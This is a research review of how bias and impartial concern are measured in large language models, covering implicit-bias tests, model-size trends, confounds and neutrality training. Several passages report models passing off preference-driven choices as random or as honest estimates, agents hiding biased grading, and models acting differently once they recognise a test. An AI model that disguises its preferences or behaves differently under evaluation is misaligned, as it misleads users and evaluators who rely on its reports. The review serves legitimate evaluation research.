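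The direct and indirect measures could show opposite trends as models get larger. In the 2024 preprint of the same study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, bias on the word lists rose with model size, while bias in the decisions and the refusal rate did not. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* later used medical word lists and reported scores of 0.45 for GPT-4o, 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The small model's low score may only reflect poor comprehension, since random pairings also score close to zero.

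Jeong and colleagues looked for the same gap in 30 models, using more than a million prompts. One of their question sets offered "unknown" as an answer, and another offered only the two groups. Chat models often abstained when they could but showed stereotyped leanings when they had to choose, especially if they were small. GPT-4o mini, for example, often abstained on gender questions in the first set but leaned towards women in the second. The two sets contain different questions, so this comparison is less controlled than the one by Khan and colleagues, who added a neutral option to otherwise identical prompts about countries.

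Jeong and colleagues also compared the internal activity of base models and their chat versions, using a measure called centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same pattern. The average between matching layers was above 0.94. They conclude that instruction tuning, their term for post-training, mainly enforces abstention and leaves the internal representations largely unchanged.

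There is good evidence that post-training increases abstention. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B, it turned more than half of the base models' biased answers on some topics into "unknown". The conclusion about representations is weaker. The similarity measure covers everything a model encodes about a question, including its grammar and topic, so the small part that concerns the groups could have changed despite a score of 0.94. The later layers, which are closest to the output, also changed more than the early ones.

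Abstention also does not fully explain their results. On questions with a clear answer, the bias score counts only definite answers, and for Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 31 to 5 after post-training. Either the chat model changed some of its definite answers, or it abstained more often when it would otherwise have given a stereotyped one.

### A trained surface or a considered answer

One explanation for the gap is that post-training hides a preference without removing it. The base model learns the preference from its training text, and post-training teaches it to stay neutral when a question is recognisably about fairness. A word game or a staffing decision doesn't trigger the neutral reply, so the preference affects the output. If this is right, neutral answers are a poor guide to how the model will treat people when it sorts job applications.

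Zahraei and colleagues found some evidence that a model can favour an answer even when it refuses to give one. When a model began to refuse, they measured the probabilities it gave to the survey's answer options. On sensitive questions, these were closer to the human averages than the answers the models gave freely, with scores of 0.718 and 0.690 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The pattern held in 19 of 23 post-trained models. The difference is small. Readings for single questions also shifted when the team relabelled the options, so only the averages mean much.

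The scores measure how closely a model's answers match survey responses from people in a given country. A model can predict Egyptian opinion well because it has learned about Egypt, without having a preference of its own. The result is a good reason not to code refusals as indifference, but it doesn't show which group a refusing model would favour.

The other explanation is that the neutral answer is the model's considered one, and the indirect test measures associations between words, or noise. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022) describes how words for women appear near words for nursing in ordinary text, much as "peanut butter" appears near "jelly". A reader can know that these words go together without thinking that women ought to be nurses. The word lists also have no neutral option, so a model that has to divide "wedding" and "office" between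 Julia and Ben may just guess which pairing the test's author intended.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models on words that are neutral in themselves but often appear near pleasant or unpleasant words. For example, "restore" often appears near "peace" and "health", while "cause" often appears near "damage" and "illness". When asked directly, the models rated the two kinds about equally pleasant. In the association test, they still paired words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. That is not a good reason to think the models have a hidden prejudice against the word "cause", so a gap between direct and indirect answers isn't enough to establish a hidden preference.

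Their other experiment is harder to interpret. They repeated the word lists for 15 social stereotypes with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Models | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced social bias in the OpenAI and Anthropic models but had almost no effect on it in the other two. It didn't reliably reduce bias involving neutral words like "cause" in any of them. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that training had emphasised, which cover race and gender but not the associations of ordinary verbs. If reasoning simply replaced loose associations with careful judgement, both kinds of bias should have fallen. The results are equally consistent with a considered egalitarian answer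 and with a concealed bias, since reasoning also gives a model the opportunity to work out what the word list is testing.

A model may also neither conceal a preference nor consider the question. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that post-training increased the indirect bias. In ambiguous contexts, the post-trained models failed to represent race in their early layers, whereas the models without this training did represent it. Sun and colleagues think the safeguards probably don't activate as a result. The model would then produce the stereotyped pairing because it hasn't registered that "black" and "white" might refer to people.

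### Looking for the preference elsewhere

A preference that matters should be detectable outside the test that first suggested it. Researchers have looked for evidence of such preferences in models' answers to reworded questions, later choices, effort and internal activity.

Rewording the prompt is the easiest check, and it applies to neutral answers as much as to biased ones. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in research for the Federal Reserve, had models divide money in simple allocation games. Most favoured equal splits, and their aversion to inequality was stronger than in similar experiments with people. But masking the social context changed their choices. The fairness may have been superficial, though it is also sensible to care less about an equal split when the prompt no longer mentions anyone to be fair to. A better test would change only the phrasing and keep the people and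 the stakes. Models' leanings between countries also shift a great deal with wording, as the previous section described, so rewording has not convincingly supported either explanation.

A model's later choices are more informative. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's odds of making a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra point of word-association bias. However, the model did both tasks in a single prompt, with matching content, so its word pairings may have influenced its decision. Bai and colleagues also say that the decision task mirrors the word task and may not represent real use.

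*Mind the Gap* supports taking many neutral answers at face value. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values for each model twice, once from abstract comparisons and once from its choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. They measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, agreement was about 0.2. Agreement rose to about 0.7 when the model could stay neutral in the abstract comparisons and the team left out its neutral answers.

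Leaving out those neutral answers improved the prediction, which suggests that the model mostly gave them where it had no firm ranking, and that forcing it to choose had added noise. If the neutral answers had hidden strong preferences, leaving them out should have removed useful information and made the prediction worse. When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few definite choices remained to build a ranking.

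Among 16 models, agreement between the two rankings rose with capability (a correlation of 0.58) when neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract comparisons. There was no clear relation when choices were forced throughout or when neutral answers were allowed throughout.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) present evidence of concealed leanings. They asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In separate conversations, they asked the same models to break a tie by picking one of two activities at random for a user. Models from OpenAI and Google, and some from Anthropic, picked their own favourites more often, and mostly presented the picks as random. This continued even when the models had a clock they could have used to choose at random.

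In another of their experiments, a user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. The threshold was the median of the model's estimates without the bet, so an unbiased model would land on the side that helped the cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Gemini often acknowledged the bet's influence in its reasoning. Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest while adjusting the number until it helped the cause.

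So a current model can present an answer as neutral even though a preference has shaped it. But the preferences here were for good causes and particular hobbies. Nobody has shown in this way that a model which calls two nationalities equal then favours one of them.

Answers about generosity need the same caution, because a model may look more concerned for others in a questionnaire than when it is trying to win a game. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models put more weight on a partner's payoff in standard preference questions than in strategic games.

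Measuring effort is a tougher test, because a preference that motivates behaviour should make a model work harder for the outcomes it favours. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first used forced choices to find how each of seven chat models ranked outcomes, including saving various numbers of people from different countries and religions. The rankings were coherent and predicted 94% of the models' choices on new pairs. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other models judged the pieces without seeing which outcome was at stake.

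Pieces written with a favoured outcome as the prize won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because pieces written with a plain instruction to try harder won 76.8% of comparisons against pieces from the same prompt without it. The models also responded to the prize, since work written for a harmful prize won only 40.5% of the time against work with no prize attached.

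This is the best evidence so far that a model can lean towards one nationality in a forced choice without pursuing that preference as a goal, but it doesn't rule out an effect on advice. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, with mixed or no effects on task performance. A model could therefore steer a user's donation towards one country without writing a better essay for that country. In one exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, however, models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

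A model may also stay neutral because it avoids moral questions in general, without favouring either group. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. All 20 strongly avoided questions that called for an ethical judgement. More capable models had stronger preferences of all kinds. If the aversion to ethical judgements follows this pattern, more capable models could give neutral answers more often for a reason unrelated to how they weigh people's interests.

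Internal measurements haven't settled the matter. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's word pairings with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, and found a correlation of 0.36 across prompts. They used embeddings from other OpenAI models because GPT-4's were not available. Embeddings also reflect which words tend to appear together, so some correlation is expected under either explanation. An internal measure would have to predict which group a model picks when it does answer, across different wordings and option labels, before its reading on a neutral answer could be good evidence about whether that answer hides a preference.

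### Models that recognise the test

All of these checks assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Betley and colleagues examined this in the bet experiment. Most models recognised the bet as an attempt to manipulate them, but only the open-weight models, whose full reasoning was available, described the prompt as a test. The team mostly had summaries for the other models, but in the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, it mentioned a test in about 5% of runs.

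The team then added a note telling the models that the prompt was an evaluation, and the models' estimates became less biased on average. A model that infers on its own that it is being tested may react the same way, even if its reasoning doesn't mention the test.

Larger models may recognise tests more often than smaller ones. They would then look more impartial in an experiment without being more impartial in use. Researchers can check for this by asking each question with and without a note saying that it is part of an evaluation, then comparing the answers. If the answers change a lot, researchers have reason to doubt the score measured without the note. A small change is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test even without the note.

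Tasks that look like ordinary work are better at revealing a preference that neutral answers may hide. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers to grade, with labels naming the models that had supposedly written them, though one model had written them all. The agents gave higher grades to answers labelled as coming from more capable models and mostly didn't mention the labels when they reported the grades. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. An experimenter could use the same design to test impartiality between people, by giving models of several sizes a set of aid applications that differ only in the applicant's country.

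## What published trends with model size show

The clearest published figures on model size and impartial beneficence show that larger models endorse it less. These figures are for chat models from 2023 and 2024, so the trend could be due to post-training as easily as to pretraining. Other studies report that larger models have more consistent preferences, or that more capable models give different reasons for choosing whom to save. None of these studies isolates the effect of pretraining scale.

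### A fall in support for impartial beneficence

Psychologists measure support for utilitarian ideas with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Guy Kahane and colleagues published in 2018. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence. One of these is that people should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them, and others are that people should give up a kidney, a leg or spare money to help someone else. The other four statements concern instrumental harm, which means hurting some people to help a larger number, for example by torturing an innocent person to prevent a bombing. In a sample of 282 people, the mean rating was 3.65 for impartial beneficence and 3.31 for instrumental harm.

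Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the scale to 15 chat models from seven developers. Because models can favour a particular number or position in a list, the team wrote six versions of the instructions, some of which reversed the order of the options or made 7 mean "strongly disagree". Each model gave 540 answers, rating every statement ten times per version and reasoning about it before each rating. As a check, the team had GPT-4 write more statements of both kinds, kept 90 after three experts reviewed them, and had nine of the models rate those too.

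Most models rejected instrumental harm more firmly than people do and endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly. The high scores for impartial beneficence came mainly from the smaller models. GPT-4 scored 3.64, almost exactly the human mean, while Claude 3 Opus (3.13) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.15) scored below it. Four developers had released models in two known sizes:

| Model | Impartial beneficence, original statements | Impartial beneficence, new statements | Instrumental harm, original statements | Instrumental harm, new statements |
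|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | 4.97 | 2.69* | 2.67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 4.48 | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 4.99 | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Yi 34B | 4.63 | 4.37 | 2.80* | 2.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 4.95 | 3.22 | 3.36 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 | 4.34 | 2.11 | 2.35 |
| Falcon 7B | 5.84 | 6.03 | 3.89* | 4.69 |
| Falcon 40B | 4.27* | 4.75 | 2.91* | 2.72 |

*The answers varied so much that the team considered the mean uninformative.

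In all four pairs, the larger model endorsed impartial beneficence less, but the size of the drop depended on the statements. For Llama 3, the drop was 1.48 points on the original statements and 0.49 on the new ones.

A lower score doesn't mean that a model weighs people's interests less equally. Only one of the five original statements is about caring for everyone equally, and a model could value all lives equally while denying that anyone has a duty to donate a kidney. A trained habit of neutrality would also lower the small models' scores, because the midpoint of 4 means "neither agree nor disagree". Llama 3 70B averaged 4.01, but its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.75, so it didn't choose the midpoint every time.

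### Other explanations for the drop

Marraffini and colleagues tested only chat models, so each score reflects both pretraining and post-training. They acknowledge that other types of model might give different results. We would see the same scores if Meta's post-training made Llama 3 70B more cautious than the 8B model about morally demanding claims.

The smaller models may also agree more readily with any statement. This would raise both kinds of score, because agreement always counts as the more utilitarian answer on this scale, and the smaller model did score higher on both in all four pairs. Averaging over the six versions of the instructions doesn't remove a tendency to agree, because they reverse the answer options but never the statement itself.

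Subtracting the score for instrumental harm from the score for impartial beneficence roughly corrects for a tendency to agree, assuming that tendency raises both scores equally. The difference shrinks with model size in three of the four pairs on the original statements (for Llama 3, from 2.80 to 1.99), but grows in all four on the new statements (for Llama 3, from 2.30 to 2.75). Some of the means are unreliable. Even so, a trend that changes direction with the choice of statements is weak evidence about how size affects impartiality.

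Evidence on whether small models tend to agree with everything is mixed. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o mini answered "Yes" to a moral dilemma even after a rewording that reversed what "Yes" and "No" meant. But Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that five chat models shifted towards "no" when a choice between two labels became a yes/no question in English. Most did so even when "no" signalled agreement. The number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 190% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31% for Llama 3.3 70B, a bias that would make the smaller model agree less. Braun's results come from questions about legal texts and may not carry over to a seven-point scale. A general tendency to agree also can't by itself explain the difference between Anthropic's two models. From Claude 3 Haiku to the more capable Opus,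 support for impartial beneficence fell from 4.43 to 3.13, but acceptance of instrumental harm rose from 2.12 to 2.97.

Refusals could also lower the scores. The team used GPT-3.5 to convert each reply into a number and told it to record a refusal as 0, which is below the bottom of the scale. The reported means cover all 540 answers, so they appear to include these zeros. If so, a model that averages 5 when it answers but refuses a fifth of the time would score 4. More frequent refusals in the larger models would then lower both kinds of score, just as a weaker tendency to agree would.

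Researchers could test these explanations by adding reversed statements, such as "It is right to care more about one's own family", and reporting refusals separately. Neither change would show whether pretraining or post-training caused any remaining drop.

### Consistent preferences and similar preferences

*Utility Engineering* compared how orderly models' preferences were with their accuracy on the MMLU exam, and found that more accurate models contradicted themselves less in forced choices. One measure was the frequency of cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. More capable models also gave more decisive answers, and a single set of fitted values predicted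 their choices better.

None of this requires impartiality. A model that always ranks Japanese lives above American lives never produces a cycle, and GPT-4o's preferences were among the more orderly despite its unequal exchange rates. Impartiality even lowers a model's decisiveness score, since a model that considers two nationalities equal should split its answers between them.

More capable models, as measured by MMLU accuracy, also had more similar preferences, even when they came from different developers. The team compared each pair of models using the cosine similarity of their fitted values, which is close to 1 when two models value the same outcomes highly. But models can become more similar by acquiring the same bias rather than by becoming more even-handed. On 150 US policy proposals, most of them clustered on the political left.

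The team suggests that the models converge because developers pretrain them on overlapping text, but they didn't test this. The main text mentions 23 models, 18 open and five proprietary, while the appendix lists 33 that the team used for most of the experiments. All 33 are chat models, so the results can't show whether the convergence was already there before post-training. Developers also use similar preference data and train on outputs from one another's models, either of which could have the same effect.

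Some of the convergence may be a by-product of less noisy answers. Noise reduces the correlation between two sets of measurements approximately as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' fitted values, the share of their variation that isn't noise. If the models' true values correlate at 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.45 when both reliabilities are 0.5 and about 0.86 when both are 0.95. Cosine similarity behaves similarly. More capable models answer more consistently, so they would appear to converge even if their underlying preferences were no more alike than those of weaker models.

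Newer results also cast doubt on the link between size and consistency. Zhou and Ackerman fitted rankings to recent chat models, and these predicted new choices about equally well for Qwen3.5-9B (93.6% correct) and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 (93.4%). A model no longer needs to be very large to make consistent forced choices, though the small model's consistency may come from more pretraining text as well as better post-training.

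In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote six variations of each, three worse and three better than the original. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should choose an outcome at least as often when it gets better, so they counted how often the model's rate of choosing it never fell as the versions improved.

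| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle model did best in both conditions, and reasoning made more difference than moving up to the next size. A single small dip counts as a failure on this test, but a model that ignores the improvements and always makes the same choice passes. Ajavi and colleagues tentatively suggest that distillation may have made the smaller models more coherent than the models they learned from.

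### Capability and judgements about whom to save

The closest result to a trend in equal weighting comes from dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 of these for *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, varying the number of people in each of two groups and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The models reasoned and then chose whom to save. Another model sorted their reasons into consequentialist ones, such as saving the most lives, and deontological ones, such as treating everyone as morally equal.

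When the groups were the same size, models with higher MMLU scores gave more deontological reasons (a correlation of −0.63 between MMLU and the consequentialist lean). When the sizes differed, they gave more consequentialist reasons (+0.43). Combining all the dilemmas hid both trends and showed no significant relation.

The results don't show whether more capable models are more impartial, because the deontological and consequentialist categories both mix impartial and partial reasons. More capable models appear closer to equal weighting because they stress equality when the same number of people is at stake on each side, and the number of people when it differs. However, the deontological category also includes saving a child because children are vulnerable and sparing the innocent rather than criminals, while the consequentialist category includes saving a doctor for their future contributions.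 Showing a trend in impartiality would require plotting the egalitarian reasons separately, along with how often each model favours one kind of person when the numbers are equal.

In January 2026, Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, reported a trend across 75 configurations with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters. Some were the same model with and without reasoning. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars that collected 40 million human decisions. For each model, Takemoto estimated how much nine factors, such as age, social status and the number of people, affected its choices, and calculated the distance D between these nine numbers and the human ones. With S for the number of parameters, the best fit was

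D ∝ S^(−0.10)

so a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to human preferences. The fit explains half of the variation between models.

Human preferences aren't impartial, though, so a model can get closer to them by becoming less impartial. People in the original experiment favoured the young over the old, for instance. A model that answers at random shows no such preference but is far from the human pattern, and it will move closer once it understands the scenarios. A better test of impartiality would use the same data to check whether the effects of age, gender, fitness and status shrink towards zero in larger models while the effect of numbers grows.

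Himmelreich's results show that a single prompt can produce a false size trend. Himmelreich gave GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person and saves five. With a short prompt that asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o mini said yes 100% of the time and GPT-4o only 14%, but GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of cases. When Himmelreich described the scenario in full, both models said yes every time. Results for the short prompt also varied by date. Nine days earlier, the same version of GPT-4o had said yes to it 30% of the time. Himmelreich adds that willingness to sacrifice one person for five may not measure impartial concern, because in people it sometimes goes with egocentric or antisocial attitudes.

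More capable models may not hold to their moral answers more firmly. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that more capable models gave in to misleading nudges less often on factual questions (a correlation of −0.78 between capability and giving in), but not on moral ones (+0.03). The study covers only nine models, so the true correlation for moral questions could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7.

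### Confounds these studies share

Samway and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain the differences they found between small and large models, since developers may give smaller models less safety training. They also tested the effect of preference data by comparing 12 versions of one 13-billion-parameter model, each trained by DPO from the same starting point on a different preference dataset. On a scale from −1 (only deontological reasons) to 1 (only consequentialist reasons), their scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41.

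Neither comparing models within one developer's family nor controlling for release date fully removes this confound. Takemoto used release date as a stand-in for improvements in training methods and found that it added nothing once the analysis accounted for size. But this control can't capture differences in training methods between models released on the same day, and 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. Takemoto notes that isolating the effect of scale would require controlled experiments.

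Distillation can obscure or reverse a size trend. Samway and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 chat models and two Llama models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model. In dilemmas where the groups differed in size, the ordinary 8B model saved the larger group 58% of the time, the ordinary 70B model 74%, and the distilled 8B model 87%. Training on R1's outputs therefore raised the rate more than increasing the number of parameters nearly ninefold. Models from different developers may also resemble each other if they are distilled from the same large models, even if their pretraining text differed.

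Comprehension affects every measure described here, but not always in the same direction. Answering at random makes a weak model look impartial between groups, but also incoherent and far from human preferences. Scores may also understate what weak models can do. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), base models did much worse than their chat versions when asked moral questions directly. A method that uses no human labels then raised accuracy on everyday moral judgements from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B. A base model's low score may therefore reflect how the experimenter asked the question.

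Finally, the models in these studies aren't independent of each other. Of the 33 chat models listed in *Utility Engineering*, 23 belong to the Llama or Qwen families. Models in a family share data, methods and staff, so testing another Qwen model adds less evidence than testing a model from a new developer. Takemoto's analysis accounts for this by grouping the 75 configurations into five families, one labelled "Other". Its estimate of the effect of size therefore has only about six degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information supports it.

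### Correlating a score with general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a method for checking whether a safety test mostly measures general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to have the same mean and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by safety test score, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

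They also calculated the correlation with training compute, which they estimated for many models as 6 × parameters × training tokens. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models, or those with more training compute, did better on the test.

| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral norms) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
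| BBQ (avoiding stereotypes when the context is ambiguous) | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| CrowS-Pairs (not preferring stereotyped sentences) | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Discrim-Eval (equal treatment in decisions such as loans) | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In these 2024 models, knowledge of moral norms rose steeply with capability, but equal treatment of social groups did not. The BBQ correlation of −0.37 is barely distinguishable from zero with only 26 models, so it isn't good evidence that more capable models are more biased.

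A strong correlation would not have revealed which stage of training was responsible, because both stages affect capability. Suppose that pretraining scale S and the quality of the post-training recipe R vary independently and by the same amount across models, and that

capability = S + R
impartiality = R

Scale has no effect on impartiality here, but the correlation between capability and impartiality is still 1/√2, or about 0.71. The correlation would be the same if impartiality depended only on scale.

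Controlling for capability can make the problem worse. A researcher might fit a line that predicts impartiality from capability and then study the residuals, or how far each model lies above or below the line. In this example, the line has a slope of one half, so the residual is R − (S + R)/2 = (R − S)/2, which falls as scale (S) rises. Large models would appear less impartial than their capability predicts, even though scale has no effect on impartiality.

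Training compute is a better measure of pretraining scale, because estimates of it mostly reflect the size of the pretraining run. But if developers with more computing power also use better recipes, compute will correlate with impartiality even when only the recipe affects impartiality.

Comparing base and chat models gives more information about the cause. Ren and colleagues made this comparison for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, and found that more capable models were more sycophantic, with correlations of −0.67 among chat models and −0.66 among 27 base models. The trend appears in base models, which have had no post-training, so post-training can't be necessary for it.

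## How post-training produces even-handed answers

The origins of even-handed answers to contested questions are easier to trace than those of sycophancy. Developers state even-handedness as a goal, train models towards it and test for it. Other developers' models can also learn it by training on those models' answers.

### Neutrality as a written target

OpenAI had rules about ChatGPT taking sides from early on. Techyes' *Openai chatgpt woke criticism culture war rules* lists two from the fine-tuning guidelines: the chatbot should not affiliate with one side, such as a political party, or judge one group as good or bad. If a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the chatbot should provide it without qualifiers.

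In May 2024 OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes defaults including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version kept the first default, and the model was also supposed to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the core idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance".

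OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity, like truthfulness, as a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction, such as a request for a one-sided speech. The model may drop defaults about tone whenever the context suggests it.

OpenAI doesn't expect more capable models to work all this out for themselves, so it trains them for neutrality. It argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but that on questions of ethics "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." This is a developer's opinion rather than a finding. OpenAI deliberately leaves the training recipe out of the Model Spec, and says only that different behaviours often need different techniques.

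The testing is better documented. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions written by OpenAI, five on each of 100 topics, worded from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It checked for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without a valid reason. OpenAI refined the grading instructions using reference answers it had written to illustrate the Model Spec's standard. The score therefore measures how well an answer fits OpenAI's own idea of objectivity, and even the reference answers don't score zero.

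Anthropic also uses a language model as a grader, and judges answers in pairs. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes how the company checked its Claude grader by having GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. A model that gives many such answers will look more or less even-handed depending on the grader.

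The US government has given developers a commercial reason to care about neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use. Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias* gives its title as "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it still wasn't clear how companies could comply. Such an order puts pressure on every developer that sells to the government at the same time, whatever the size of its models.

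### When the target moves

*SpecEval* (2025) lists revisions of OpenAI's Model Spec in February and April 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list more in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. Some of these changes are relevant to political questions. In September 2025 OpenAI changed how its models should refuse, so that they would give more helpful and transparent answers near safety boundaries. The August 2026 version clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which charged political questions often contain.

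Newer models are usually more capable. If developers also train for more even-handedness each year, even-handedness will rise with capability even if capability has no effect on it.

A change in the scoring rules can produce a trend without any change in bias. In the invented example below, an older and a newer model each answer 100 political questions.

| Model | Balanced | Declined | One-sided | Score if declining counts as neutral | Score if declining counts as bias |
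|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| Newer | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90 | 85 |

Both models give ten one-sided answers. They tie under the first rule, but the newer model is 25 points better under the second. If the older model's developer trained it to decline such questions, the second rule penalises it for doing so.

OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its own results. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, it reported much better adherence than the previous May. It said policy updates may explain some of the difference but credited most of it to better alignment. In 2026 OpenAI again described a small effect from measuring older models against newer policies.

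In OpenAI's political bias evaluation, the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than GPT-4o and o3. If SemiAnalysis is right that all these models share one base model, pretraining scale didn't cause the drop, though readers could easily attribute it to a bigger or better base model. Capability doesn't explain the older models' scores either, since the more capable o3 had a worst-case bias score of 0.138, against 0.107 for GPT-4o. GPT-5's lead may also come partly from the grading, because GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers.

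Developers can make a model more neutral without training it. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt led many models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. A study of even-handedness should therefore record any standing instructions that a developer adds to the prompt, because they can differ between models or change over time.

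### Neutral answers learned from chat logs

A model can become neutral even if its developer has no neutrality policy. For example, Bhatia and colleagues found that the same Llama 3 base model became much more neutral on immigration after SFT on WildChat, but its neutrality hardly changed after SFT on Alpaca.

To measure a model's stance, Bhatia and colleagues collected 550 questions about values, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular points during training, the model generated five answers to every question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The team averaged these probabilities for each topic and tracked how the averages changed during each stage of training.

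GPT-4o's labels appear reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 of them and agreed with 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label in 93% of 25,000 cases. But the "neutral" label covers both answers that discuss each side and answers that avoid the question.

To find out where the neutrality came from, the team searched both datasets for examples similar to the test questions. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. The team examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, of which 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced. If that sample is typical, about 45% of the relevant WildChat examples are refusals and about 27% are balanced.

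A model fine-tuned to imitate this mixture learns to decline questions as well as to give balanced answers, and it probably declines more often. OpenAI's evaluation counts refusals without a valid reason as bias, so the same fine-tuning could raise a model's neutrality on the other test and worsen its score on OpenAI's.

WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's early guidelines required the people training ChatGPT to keep it from taking sides. That rule may therefore have affected another company's base model through WildChat's chat logs. The link to the guidelines is an inference that Bhatia and colleagues don't make.

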